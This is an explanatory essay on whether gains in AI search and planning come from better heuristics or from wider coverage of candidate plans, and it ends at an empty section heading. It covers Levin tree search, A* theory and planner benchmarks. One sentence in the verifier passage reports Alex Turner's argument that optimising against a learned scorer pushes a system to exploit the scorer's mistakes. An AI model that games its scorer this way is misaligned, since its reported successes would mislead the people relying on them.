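# Where gains in AI search and planning come from: better heuristics or wider coverage of candidate plans

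## How a search finds a plan, and three ways to improve it

AI search programs find plans that nobody has written in advance. A program generates possible actions, works out where each would lead, and continues until it finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Chess programs use search to choose moves, and logistics software can use it to plan deliveries. Systems built on language models search among computer programs, proofs and lines of reasoning. A *candidate plan* is any sequence of actions, program, proof or line of reasoning that the system might adopt.

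A search system can improve by getting better at judging what to try, or by examining more candidate plans or more varied ones. In either case, an outside observer sees only a higher success rate and can't tell which change caused it.

Search is hard because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A planner that makes N decisions (the *depth*) with K options at each (the *branching factor*) faces K^N possible sequences, as Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues explain in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review of how people think ahead. Ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion plans, so a practical search has to leave nearly all of them unexamined.

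### A delivery, step by step

Suppose a van has to take a parcel from a depot to a house on the far bank of a river. Three roads lead from the depot, one each to a quay, a market and a hill. Lanes run from the quay to five piers, all of them dead ends. A road runs from the market over a bridge to the house, which is 10 kilometres from the depot by this route. Another road runs from the hill over a dam and reaches the house after 17 kilometres.

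The program has to find these routes. It can look up which roads lead on from a place it knows about, one place at a time, which researchers call *expanding* the place. To decide what to expand, it needs a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of which states or actions are promising. Here the heuristic is the straight-line distance to the house. This is a *value function* because it scores a state (the place the van has reached) by how close it is to success. A heuristic can instead be a *policy*, which gives each possible next action a probability. For example, a dispatcher who knows the area might put 70% on the market road, 20% on the hill road and 10% on the quay road.

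*Greedy best-first search* always expands the state that its heuristic rates as closest to the goal. With straight-line distances it runs like this:

| Expansion | Place expanded | What turns up (straight-line km to the house) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depot | Quay (2), market (5), hill (7) |
| 2 | Quay | Five piers (1 to 3) |
| 3 to 7 | The piers, one by one | Nothing |
| 8 | Market | Bridge (4) |
| 9 | Bridge | The house |

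The search used six of its nine expansions on the quay and its piers, which are close to the house but on the wrong side of the river.

The loop has five parts. The program proposes actions, estimates the states they lead to, chooses what to expand next, and stops when it finds a plan or uses up its allowance. The fifth part is selecting among complete plans. Here, the program would have two routes to select from if it continued for two more expansions, to the hill and the dam. It would select one using a *verifier*, meaning whatever judges whether a candidate is correct or good. In this case the verifier might be the road authority's list of closures; elsewhere it is a proof checker, a test suite or a learned scorer. Learned scorers make mistakes, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues that searching all possible plans for the highest score gives a system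 an incentive to find those mistakes.

In games, a search can correct its early estimates by considering the opponent's replies. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model of how people play 4-in-a-row, a relative of noughts and crosses on a 4 × 9 board with more than 10^16 unfinished positions. In their example, the model lists two moves for black and scores the resulting positions. It takes the better move, lists two replies for white, and scores those. White will pick the reply that is worst for black, so the lower of the two scores replaces the original score of black's move. The next round starts from whichever of black's moves now looks best. This is *tree search*, which branches over possible next steps and uses later positions to judge earlier ones. The delivery program doesn't revise earlier scores this way, so the quay's score stays the same even after five dead ends in a row.

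### Guidance, budget and spread

If the program is limited to six expansions and uses straight-line distances, it fails after examining the depot, the quay and four piers. Any one of three changes would let it find a plan.

One is better *guidance*, the quality of the heuristics that decide what a search looks at. Replace straight-line distance with an estimate of driving distance, drawn perhaps from past deliveries. The market now scores 7 kilometres, the hill 12 and the quay 14. The program expands the depot, the market and the bridge, and it has the route after three expansions. (How the saving grows with the size of the problem needs some formulas, which come later.)

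The operator can instead keep the poor heuristic and raise the *budget*, the number of states or candidate plans that the search examines. Nine expansions are enough to find a plan.

The remaining change increases the *spread*, which is how different the examined candidates are from one another at a given budget. The heuristic and the number of expansions, six, stay the same. Suppose the program takes turns among the three roads out of the depot and uses straight-line distance only to choose among the places each road leads to. It expands the depot, the quay, the market, the hill, one pier and then the bridge, and finds the house with this last expansion.

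It is easy to overestimate how much a set of candidate plans varies. Routes to five different piers are five different plans, but they all share the same mistake. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models for use inside a search, argues that varied wording, or even varied meaning, helps only if the candidates differ along the axes that the search needs. For tasks with several objectives, the candidates need to make different, competent trade-offs among those objectives.

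A robot-planning experiment shows the effect of increasing the search budget while keeping the heuristic fixed. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studies planners that use a world model, a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions. The planners score each candidate sequence of actions by how close its predicted outcome is to an image of the goal. On Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, the search found a working plan in 12.5% of 144 trials when it scored 320 sequences, and in 67.4% when it scored 9,000 using the same model and score.

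The choice between depth and breadth concerns how to divide a given budget of expansions, though people often use those terms for the separate choice between a better heuristic and a wider search. A program with six expansions can follow one road for six junctions or look one junction down six roads. For large decision trees, Kuperwajs and colleagues report that the best division is to take few samples at each level so as to reach deep ones, except in poor environments or with very small budgets, where sampling broadly does marginally better. This result doesn't settle whether to improve the heuristic or widen the search next. A deeper search may also have a larger budget, and experiments that report only depth don't separate the effects of the two.

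The word "coverage" also has several meanings. In papers on automated planning, it means the number of benchmark *tasks solved* within the planner's limits. In papers on language models, it usually means *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@k gives a model credit even if nothing in the system could pick out the correct answer, whereas a planner gets credit only for a plan it returns. Zhang and Li use "coverage" in a sense close to pass@k, and their results show that the two measures can differ widely. On PointMaze, where the planner steers a ball through a maze, the final candidates of the small search included a successful one in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-scored candidate succeeded in 56.2%. Wider coverage *of candidate plans* has a third meaning, which describes the search rather than its results. It means a larger budget, a greater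 spread, or both.

### Why the credit is hard to divide

On the delivery map, the three changes are easy to distinguish because the program lists every road out of a place. Many systems can't list every option. A language model writing the next step of a proof has far too many possible continuations, so its policy determines which ones the search can consider. If a delivery program considered only the two roads its policy ranked highest, and the policy ranked the market road last, the search would never find the bridge, however large its budget. Retraining the policy to rank the market road second would bring the bridge route into the search, so a change to guidance would widen coverage.

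According to *Vector Policy Optimization*, ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on whichever strategy currently earns the most reward and suppresses alternatives early, even when they would have led to better results. A model trained this way may give a better first answer but a narrower set of candidates.

Even the Push-T result depends on the score as well as the budget. In each round, the planner samples a batch of action sequences, keeps the best-scored ones, and samples the next batch around them. The small search ran 5 rounds of 64 sequences and the large one ran 30 rounds of 300, so the larger budget also applied the score many more times. Zhang and Li executed every member of the final batch and found that a random member succeeded 1.8% of the time after the small search and 66.7% after the large one. Repeated selection by the score must have raised that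 average, because more blind samples could not have. The top-scored member of the large search's final batch also succeeded 66.7% of the time, no better than a random member. Testing only that final choice would make the score look worthless, even though it had guided the whole search.

Some gains depend on combining two parts of a planner. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, a study from Ohio State University, divided a language-model planner into a generator of candidates, a discriminator that scores them, and a planning algorithm. Tree search beat re-ranking finished candidates only when the discriminator was right at least about 90% of the time, which the tested models did not reliably achieve. It was also 10 to 20 times slower than having the model correct its answer repeatedly. Because the measured benefit of tree search was about zero with a weak discriminator and positive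 with a strong one, no single number describes its contribution. Zhang and Li found that better scoring can also fail to help on its own. They trained two new scorers for their planners, and both ranked a fixed set of candidates better than the original score, but neither raised the success rate.

The division between guidance and budget is also less clear over time. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that developers can train a model on the good lines of reasoning that a search has found. A large search budget one year can therefore produce a better policy the next. Whether that gain counts as guidance or budget depends on whether one includes the earlier search.

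Psychologists have the same difficulty with human chess players. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether experts win by recognising patterns or by searching deeper. Some studies found no difference in search between experts and novices. Others made players move under time pressure or count backwards, which was meant to impair search but not recognition, and experts' play suffered more than novices'. In 4-in-a-row, where a fitted model can estimate both, stronger players plan deeper and overlook fewer features of the board.

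### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To attribute a gain to one part of a search, an experiment has to hold the other parts constant. A test of guidance should run the old and new heuristics in the same search, on the same tasks, with the same proposals, budget and verifier. A test of budget should keep the same heuristic and the same rule for selecting the final plan. A test of spread should fix the number of candidates, because a method that adds variety by producing more candidates also changes the budget.

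A search with fewer expansions can still take longer. Suppose that each driving-distance estimate made an expansion take four times as long as it does with straight-line distance. The better-guided search's three expansions would then take as long as twelve expansions using straight-line distance, making it slower than the nine-expansion search. Expansions and time are both valid measures, but they measure different things, so a comparison should give both. Wei and colleagues call for a standard way of reporting computation in language-model search for this sort of reason.

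Zhang and Li's work gives a small example of why planning methods should be compared with equal amounts of search. On Push-T, a single large search succeeded more often than repeated replanning from new observations (67.4% against 36.1%), but it scored 9,000 sequences while replanning scored only 1,920. In a separate test with equal totals, the single search still succeeded more often, but by a much smaller margin (70 of 144 episodes against 52).

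Search methods also need to be compared at more than one budget. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (2026) compared four search rules (greedy, beam, tree and evolutionary) on twelve discovery tasks. Each kept 64 live candidates, had 500 evaluations and ran three times per task with different random seeds. Different rules led at different budgets, and none was the most efficient on every task, so a test at a single budget could have put a different rule first. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) found that the budget needed also varied among world-model planners. By the paper's own calibration, 6 of the 16 pairings of a model with a task needed more than 26.7% of the full planning budget, and 14 needed less than 80%. In a few episodes, the smaller calibrated budget succeeded where the full one failed. These cases show that more search can hurt, but not how often.

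### Two positions

The case for better heuristics is that a well-guided search has to examine few candidates. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), the company's account of its Go program, says that the key was making an enormous search space manageable. A policy network narrowed the search to the moves most likely to win, and a value network estimated the winner without playing the game out. The account also says that the chess computer Deep Blue searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did. Andy Okun reported from the match venue in Wuzhen that a later AlphaGo, the one that played the champion Ke Jie, used a tenth of its predecessor's computation. In *From MiniMax to Manhattan* (1997), Marsland and Björnsson had expected that further major improvements in chess would have to come from knowledge, because each extra move of lookahead helps less than the one before. *Gradient descent doesn't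 select for inner search*, an essay about what training produces inside neural networks, argues that search uses computation and memory that a system with a fixed budget could have used to run a better policy.

On the other side, people who favour wider coverage point out that even good judgement makes errors. Their usual example is the early history of computer chess in Marsland and Björnsson, whatever the two expected to come next. The first programs imitated people by looking at only a few plausible moves in each position. They often discarded good moves and played poorly. Programs that examined every move, except those that could not affect the result, displaced them, and faster hardware greatly strengthened even programs with elementary chess knowledge. Zhang and Li make a similar argument about current world-model planners. They argue that the score often fails to pick out a successful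 plan that the search has already found, and that a wider search and replanning account for much of the success that readers had credited to the score. *Vector Policy Optimization* argues for more varied candidates rather than simply more of them. If a search is going to choose among a model's outputs, the paper argues, the best training may be one that preserves several competent strategies, even when only one final objective counts.

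## How much search a better heuristic saves

On the delivery map, replacing straight-line distance with driving distance cut the search from nine expansions to three. That map, with only a dozen places, is too small to show how the saving changes as plans get longer. A small improvement in a heuristic compounds over every decision in a plan. On long tasks it can therefore help far more than any feasible increase in the search budget, although on some problems even a nearly perfect heuristic saves almost no search.

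### Drawing complete plans

The simplest search draws complete candidate plans independently from a policy and runs a verifier on each. If each plan is correct with probability p, at least one of n plans is correct with probability 1 − (1−p)^n. The first correct plan takes 1/p draws on average. When n is much smaller than 1/p, doubling n roughly doubles the chance of success, but the returns then diminish. The chance is about 63% after 1/p draws, and reaching 95% takes about 3/p.

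Suppose a task needs 20 steps, with one right action at each, and the policy picks the right action half the time. A whole plan is correct with probability 0.5^20, so the first success takes about 1,050,000 draws on average. If the policy improves to 0.6 per step, the figure falls to about 27,000, which is 38 times fewer. The factor is (0.6/0.5)^20, and it depends heavily on the length of the plan:

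| Steps | Expected draws at 0.5 per step | Expected draws at 0.6 per step | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 165 | 6 times |
| 20 | 1,050,000 | 27,000 | 38 times |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 750 million | 1,470 times |

A developer with the weaker policy needs 38 times as many draws to match the stronger one on 20-step tasks, and 1,470 times as many on 40-step tasks. On a 20-step task, taking ten times as many draws helps as much as raising the per-step probability from 0.5 to 0.56.

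The example assumes that every step is equally hard and that only one plan works. If several plans work, p is the sum of their probabilities. If the policy gives the right action a probability near 1 at 19 steps and 1% at the other, p is about 1 in 100, and only improving that step will raise p much. Measured pass@k curves for language models average over problems with very different values of p, so no single p reproduces them.

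### Searching in order of probability

Independent draws repeat work, because many of them start with the same actions and some are identical. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) introduced Levin tree search, which uses the same kind of policy without the repetition. Each partial plan has a probability π, the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions, and a length d, which counts the starting state as 1. The search always expands the partial plan with the lowest d/π. Orseau and colleagues proved that it reaches a solution within d/π expansions, where d/π is the lowest ratio of any solution.

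With the dispatcher's probabilities from the delivery example (70% for the market road, 20% for the hill and 10% for the quay), the market's score is 2/0.7, or about 2.9, compared with 10 for the hill and 20 for the quay. The program, which expands the lowest score first, expands the depot, the market, the bridge and the house. That is four expansions, within the limit of 5.7. Suppose a worse dispatcher puts 70% on the quay, 25% on the hill and 5% on the market. The program tries the quay straight after the depot, but the quay's 70% is split among five piers, so each pier's score is about 21. The house has a score of 16 by the route over the hill and the dam, so the program reaches it on the fifth expansion without visiting any pier.

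The proof considers the moment the search reaches a solution of cost c. Everything expanded by then costs at most c, so the length of each branch of the search tree is at most c times the branch's probability. The probabilities of all the branches add up to at most 1. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) compares the probability to a litre of water that divides at every fork and still amounts to one litre at the tips. The branch lengths therefore add up to at most c, so the search has made at most c expansions.

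Dividing by length matters because a search that followed probability alone could go down an endless corridor that has probability 0.5 and never try a solution that has probability 0.25. The bound is also hard to improve on, since Orseau and Lelis showed in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021) that for any policy and any search algorithm there are problems that take nearly d/π expansions.

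The best way to use a fixed amount of search depends on how many solutions there are. In a problem with 20 steps, two options at each step and an uninformed policy, Levin tree search needs about 2 million expansions to find a single solution, and independent sampling needs about 20 million. If half of all 20-step plans work, sampling needs two plans on average, or about 40 steps. Levin tree search still needs at least a million expansions, because it expands every shorter plan before it completes a 20-step one.

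Orseau and colleagues tested plan sampling and Levin tree search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with a neural network as the policy. Sampling one plan per level solved 669 levels, and sampling up to 200 per level solved 881. Levin tree search solved all 1,000 with 6.6 million expansions in total, slightly more than the 5.8 million used by sampling up to 200 plans. When they replaced the network with a policy that treated all moves as equally likely, the same search solved 88 levels, even though its total budget was larger, at up to 100,000 expansions for each level.

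Search can also combine a policy with a value function. Orseau and Lelis multiply each partial plan's score by a factor that estimates how much more search it will take to reach a solution from there. In their example, the solution is at depth d in a tree with two branches at every fork, and the policy is no better than chance. The policy alone gives a bound on search effort that roughly doubles with each extra level. With a heuristic that recognises every wrong branch, the search expands only the d + 1 nodes on the path to the solution. A poor heuristic can make the bound worse than the policy's own, but not if the factor never overestimates the remaining search.

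### When some plans are better than others

In many tasks, plans vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. Suppose quality is normally distributed and a perfect verifier picks the best of n randomly drawn plans. On average, the best of 10 plans is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in the number of plans adds less than the one before.

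A policy that raises average quality by one standard deviation improves the best draw by the same amount, however many draws are made. To match it with the old policy, a searcher making 10 draws would need about 11 times as many, one making 100 would need about 26 times as many, and one making 1,000 would need about 50 times as many. Better guidance therefore saves proportionally more draws in larger searches.

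Greater spread also helps more as the number of draws grows. If the standard deviation rises by 31% and the mean stays the same, the best of 1,000 draws improves by about one original standard deviation, while the best of 10 improves by only about half that. These figures assume a normal distribution, and extra draws help more if exceptional plans are more common than it implies.

### Where a nearly perfect heuristic barely helps

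Finding a plan with the lowest possible cost, and proving that it is one, is harder than finding any solution or a good one. The standard algorithm for this is A∗ (pronounced "A star"). For each state, it adds the cost of getting there, g, to the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost, h, and it expands the state with the lowest total. If h never overestimates, the first plan that A∗ returns has the lowest possible cost. To guarantee this, A∗ has to expand every state it can reach whose total is below that cost, since any of them might lead to a lower-cost plan.

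*How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) studies A∗ with an almost perfect heuristic, one whose estimates equal the true remaining cost minus a small constant, such as 1. For several standard planning problems, the number of states A∗ must expand still grows exponentially with the size of the task.

Their clearest case is Gripper, in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. When the number of balls is even, the shortest plans move two balls per trip, and it makes no difference which two go first. With two exceptions, every state with an even number of balls in each room therefore lies on some shortest plan, counting carried balls as part of the room the robot is in. About half of all reachable states meet this condition. With a perfect heuristic, the total for such a state (steps taken so far plus estimated steps remaining) would equal the length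 of the shortest plan. If the heuristic is 1 too low, the total falls below that length, and A∗ has to expand the state. The other states lie on plans only two steps longer than the shortest, so if the heuristic is 3 too low, A∗ has to expand nearly all of them as well.

| Balls | Steps in the cheapest plan | Reachable states | Expanded, heuristic 1 too low | Expanded, heuristic 3 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
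| 4 | 11 | 256 | 125 | 246 |
| 8 | 23 | 11,776 | 5,885 | 11,758 |
| 12 | 35 | 376,832 | 188,413 | 376,806 |
| 16 | 47 | 10,092,544 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

With 16 balls, a heuristic that is wrong by 3 in a 47-step plan rules out only 34 of every ten million states. Helmert and Röger proved similar results for a lift that collects passengers and for stacking blocks. With an error of 1, a search for how to move one block from the top of a 15-block tower to the bottom takes at least 103 million expansions. Real heuristics are usually much less accurate. In *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*, Helmert and Mattmüller (2008) found that the better ones tend to return estimates proportional to the true cost, so their errors grow with the task. They also found that other heuristics' estimates can be too low by arbitrarily large factors.

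Helmert and Röger concluded that beyond a certain point it is "basically fruitless" to refine the estimates. That is a fair conclusion about A∗ and its relatives, and more computation helps little either, because each extra pair of balls multiplies the work by about five. Changing the search helps more. In a 2007 version of the paper, they noted that a planner that treats the balls as interchangeable can solve Gripper tasks of any size in polynomial time. Dropping the requirement to find a shortest plan also helps, because most of the difficulty lies in proving that no shorter plan exists. FF, a planner that accepts any working plan, solved all 20 standard Gripper tasks in a few milliseconds, while two leading optimal planners of the time solved no more than 8.

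### Fewer levels or fewer branches

Earlier theory had been much more encouraging. Helmert and Röger cite a 1977 result by Pohl that if a heuristic's error is constant, A∗'s work grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. Pohl assumed a single goal and only one route to each state. The second assumption fails badly in Gripper, where the robot can reach the same arrangement of balls by moving them in many different orders.

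Dinh, Dinh and colleagues (2012), in *The Time Complexity of A∗ with Approximate Heuristics on Multiple-Solution Search Spaces*, derived a bound that makes room for both outcomes. Let b be the branching factor, d the depth of the cheapest solution and δ the heuristic's largest proportional error, so that δ = 0.2 can mean estimates up to 20% too low. A∗ then expands at most

2b^(δd) + d·N

states, where N is the number of solutions that cost less than (1 + δ) times the cheapest. Searching without a heuristic takes about b^d. With ten branches and a depth of ten, an error of 20% brings the first term down from ten billion to 200. The second term is where Gripper's trouble comes in, because a tree with an enormous number of near-cheapest solutions can make N almost as large as the whole search. Dinh and colleagues proved that in the worst case A∗ does nearly as much work as brute force however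 accurate the heuristic is, provided it is not perfect.

In experiments by Dinh and colleagues, the savings varied widely between knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. On one problem with 23 items, a heuristic with a guaranteed error of at most 50% cut the expansions from 1,636,093 to 94. On another of the same type, it cut them from 906,305 to 158,012. On a problem in which each item's value equals its weight, the same guarantee cut them only from 900,630 to 731,425, probably because many different sets of items come close to the limit, which makes N large. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that the real errors may also have been smaller than the guarantee, so they ran a second experiment on partly filled Latin squares (grids in which no symbol repeats in a row or column) with known solutions, where they could set the error exactly.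 The exponent fell with the error at roughly 80% of the predicted rate.

In *Time complexity of iterative-deepening-A∗*, Korf, Reid and Edelkamp (2001) analysed a version of A∗ that saves memory by running repeated depth-first searches with a rising cost limit. In their analysis, a heuristic reduces the search depth by a constant number of levels without changing the branching factor.

The two views differ on whether a heuristic saves more search when the solution is further away. Suppose there are three branches at each step. On Korf, Reid and Edelkamp's account, a heuristic that removes ten levels reduces the search by a factor of 3^10, about 59,000, whether the solution is 20 steps away or 40. On Dinh and colleagues' account, a heuristic with a 50% error reduces the search by roughly the same factor at 20 steps, but by a factor of 3^20, about 3.5 billion, at 40 steps, as long as near-optimal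 solutions are rare.

The disagreement comes from Korf, Reid and Edelkamp's assumption that the heuristic's values have the same distribution at every level of the tree as they have very deep in it. Dinh and colleagues point out that this can't hold for a heuristic that always returns at least a fixed fraction of the true cost. Such a heuristic rules out every state, including the starting one, until the cost limit reaches that fraction of the solution's depth, so the number of levels it saves grows with the depth. Zahavi, Felner and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting the Performance of IDA∗ using Conditional Distributions*, likewise found the earlier formula accurate only at levels where the assumed distribution holds. If a heuristic keeps its proportional accuracy as tasks get longer, then, the search it saves grows exponentially; otherwise it may help only as much as multiplying the search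 budget by a fixed factor.

### Solutions that no budget reaches

None of the exchange rates above holds when the policy gives a necessary action zero probability. The plan then has p = 0, so 1 − (1−p)^n is zero for every n, and d/π is infinite.

Language models produce a milder version of this problem. In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts*, Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) applied Levin tree search to lines of reasoning, using the model's own probabilities as the policy. Under a fixed limit on model queries, it matched or beat the other search methods they tried on block-stacking, logic and sorting tasks. The program samples a few possible next steps at each point and searches only among those, so their version of the bound covers only solutions whose every step was sampled.

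That condition can often fail even when the program rarely misses the right step at any one point. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, each sampled continuation is right with probability 0.5, and the program samples five continuations at each point without ever resampling. It misses the right step 3% of the time at each point, but loses the solution 47% of the time over all 20 steps. If the probability is 0.6, it loses the solution 19% of the time. Better guidance here makes the search faster and raises the highest success rate that any budget could reach within the sampled tree.

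A searcher can guard against a wrong policy by giving half the search effort to unguided search. Orseau and colleagues do this in Levin tree search by averaging the policy's probability for each whole plan with that from a uniform policy, which treats all actions as equally likely. The average is never less than half of either probability, so the d/π bound is at most twice the better of the two policies' bounds. Averaging therefore at most doubles the bound when the policy is right, which is little next to the factor of 38 in the 20-step example. The search can still reach any solution at a finite depth when the policy is wrong.

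Needing twice as many draws still matters when the number of draws is fixed. On problems so hard that success is roughly proportional to the number of draws, halving the guided draws nearly halves the success rate. The unguided draws also offer little protection on long tasks. With four actions and 20 steps, there are about a trillion plans, and the unguided half of the draws will rarely find the right one.

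If the policy is good in general and wrong at only a few steps, mixing in a little randomness at every step takes much less search. Suppose a policy gives zero probability to the right action at just one of those 20 steps, and we mix in 1% of the uniform policy throughout. The right action at that step now has a probability of 0.25%, which multiplies the bound by 400. The small loss at the other 19 steps brings the total factor to about 480, which is large but far less than a trillion.

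In Sokoban, Orseau and colleagues added 1% noise to the network's probabilities, which cut the total expansions of Levin tree search from 6.6 million to 5.0 million. The search took more expansions on easier levels and fewer on the hardest, where the policy had been most misleading. They suspect the policy was misleading because it had learned only from levels it could solve with a single sampled plan, about 65% of them.

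## Automated planners: changing the exploration or changing the heuristic

Adding a little randomness helped one learned policy on one kind of puzzle. General-purpose planners allow much broader tests of the same idea, because the heuristic and the rule for choosing what to expand are separate pieces of code. Researchers can replace one, keep the other fixed and rerun hundreds of tasks. They have tried replacing each, and both changes have produced large gains.

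### Two heuristics and where they stall

A classical planning task consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. A state is a set of facts, such as "the van is at the depot". Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The effects are predictable, and the planner knows the full starting state. Researchers usually write tasks in PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language), which separates the *domain*, such as parcel delivery with its driving and unloading actions, from the particular task, with its own van, roads and parcels. A domain-independent planner receives only this description and has to derive a heuristic from it. In *satisficing* planning, any plan that reaches the goal is acceptable, regardless of its length.

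One standard heuristic comes from FF, the planner that solved the Gripper tasks in milliseconds. FF simplifies the task so that actions never make a fact false. A van that drives from the depot to a farm is then in both places at once. FF finds a plan for this simplified task, called a relaxed plan, and uses its cost as the estimate. The *landmark-count* heuristic uses landmarks, facts that must become true at some point in every plan. In its simplest form, the estimate is the number of landmarks the search has yet to reach.

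Suppose a van at a depot carries one parcel for a farm and another for a mill. The farm and the mill are each one road from the depot, in opposite directions. The landmarks are the van being at the farm, the van being at the mill, and the two deliveries.

| After this action | Steps really left | FF estimate | Landmarks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Drive to the farm | 4 | 4 | 3 |
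| Unload the farm parcel | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Drive back to the depot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Drive to the mill | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unload the mill parcel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The FF estimate starts one too low because the van never has to drive back in the simplified problem. It also doesn't fall when the van makes its first useful move. The landmark count stops falling later, when the van returns to the depot.

In larger tasks, thousands of connected states can share one estimate, forming a region that planning researchers call a plateau. Greedy best-first search usually breaks ties by expanding the oldest state first, so on a plateau it finishes each level before going one step deeper. If every state leads to ten new ones and the exit is six steps away, the search may expand more than 100,000 states before finding it.

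The opening actions of the relaxed plan are *preferred operators*, which the planner treats as more promising than the other available actions. At the start of the delivery task, driving to the farm and driving to the mill would be preferred over taking any of the twenty other roads out of the depot. The planner keeps a second queue for states reached through preferred operators and alternates between the two queues. *Boosting* gives the second queue extra turns.

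### The same heuristic in a different order

Triangle search tries to escape plateaus without any new information. It keeps a separate queue for each depth and works in passes. The first pass expands the best-rated state at the first level. Each later pass expands one more state at every level reached so far, then one at the next level. Six passes therefore take 21 expansions and reach the sixth level. The search may not have found a way off the plateau by then, but it can't stay among the shallow states, because it ranks states only against others at the same depth.

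*Base Strategy Still Matters*, a 2026 workshop paper by Thayer, Lemons and Seipp, compared this search with others inside Fast Downward, a widely used planning system. Every run used the same benchmark tasks, with 15 minutes of processor time and 8 GB of memory. The table shows the number of tasks solved. Under *lazy evaluation*, the planner queues a state using its parent's estimate and calculates the state's own estimate only when expanding it.

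| Search | With FF | With landmark-count |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 458 | 605 |
| Greedy, lazy evaluation | 464 | 597 |
| Greedy, preferred operators | 622 | 593 |
| Greedy, both | 682 | 603 |
| Rectangle | 470 | 486 |
| Triangle | 576 | 688 |

Switching from greedy to triangle search adds 118 tasks with FF and 83 with landmark-count. The heuristic is the same in each comparison, so these gains come from the order of expansion. In the same table, replacing FF with landmark-count adds 147 tasks to greedy search and 112 to triangle search. Making both changes adds 230, a little less than 265, the sum of the separate gains of 118 and 147, so the two changes partly fix the same failures.

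More exploration did not always help in these results. With landmark-count, rectangle search, a close relative of triangle search, solved 119 fewer tasks than plain greedy search. The value of preferred operators also depends on the heuristic. With FF, greedy search solves 224 more tasks when it uses both preferred operators and lazy evaluation. With landmark-count, neither technique increases the number of tasks solved, alone or combined.

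LAMA, which Richter and Westphal published in 2010 and which researchers still use as the standard for comparison, solved 878 of the same tasks. It runs greedy search with both the FF and landmark heuristics, each with its own queues, and adds preferred operators, boosting and lazy evaluation. After finding a plan, it keeps looking for better ones, which doesn't affect the number of tasks solved. We can't credit LAMA's lead of 196 over the best greedy search with FF to the landmark heuristic alone, because Thayer and colleagues didn't run the two heuristics together without the other parts. They also didn't add preferred operators to triangle search, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would add up.

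Triangle search's gains over LAMA are concentrated in a few domains. With the FF heuristic, it solved 21 more tasks than LAMA in Snake and 18 more in NoMystery, but it solved far fewer tasks overall. With the landmark-count heuristic, it solved 96 tasks that LAMA failed on. These results are useful for combining planners, but they come from a single benchmark suite, and a different mix of domains could change the average gain considerably.

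Triangle search also expanded fewer states per second than greedy search, because it keeps creating and discarding queues. It still did better than greedy search in the same amount of time, which strengthens the case that its advantage came from the order in which it expanded states.

### How much of the knowledge is just variety

Preferred operators are hard to classify because they carry information from the relaxed plan, but a second queue of any kind also makes the search more varied. *A Comparison of Knowledge-Based GBFS Enhancements and Knowledge-Free Exploration* (Valenzano, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2014) separated the two effects by replacing the information with random choices.

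They first tried *epsilon-greedy* selection, in which the search usually expands the best-rated state but with probability ε expands a random state from the queue. On 790 tasks from three planning competitions, greedy search with the FF heuristic solved 528. With ε at 0.2, it solved 585 on average over ten runs, improving in 14 of the 30 domains and getting worse in one. Even when three-quarters of its choices were random, it solved 546. The heuristic's errors evidently occur in clusters, and a few random expansions are enough to escape them.

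Next they tested a random version of preferred operators. For each state, they put as many successors in the second queue as the real method would have, but chose them at random. Greedy search solved 527 tasks without a second queue, 554 with the random one and 607 with the real one, so about a third of the benefit came from variety and two-thirds from knowledge. With the context-enhanced additive heuristic, which is also based on relaxed tasks, the figures were 492, 535 and 584, and variety accounted for nearly half the benefit. When the second queue contained only operators that the heuristic had *not* preferred, the benefit almost vanished with FF and turned slightly negative with the other heuristic.

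Second heuristics did less well against their random control. Valenzano and colleagues paired FF with landmark-count, and then with a heuristic that gave each state a random whole number from 0 to 100. When the planner shuffled each state's successors before queueing them, the landmark pairing solved 587 tasks and the random pairing solved 586. In the planner's standard order, the landmark pairing led by 604 to 585. With boosted preferred operators, it led by 713 to 698 in LAMA's default order but trailed by 676 to 687 with shuffled successors.

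Landmarks contributed real knowledge in some domains, though those totals don't show it. On 70 transport, parking and grid-visiting tasks, FF alone solved 34, adding the random second heuristic raised this to about 46, and adding landmarks instead raised it to 67. On 60 cybersecurity and woodworking tasks, FF alone solved 35, random numbers raised this to about 55, and landmarks lowered it to 31. Over the whole benchmark, the random control shows that any source of disagreement with FF could have produced most of the 76-task increase seen with landmarks. Without that control, a researcher would naturally credit the increase to better guidance.

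Random exploration also helped full LAMA, which solved 723 tasks instead of 713 with ε at 0.05. The gain was larger under the other orderings. The gain of 10 is much smaller than the 57 tasks that plain search gained from ε-greedy selection, as one would expect if LAMA's several queues already supply much of the variety.

### Looking for something new

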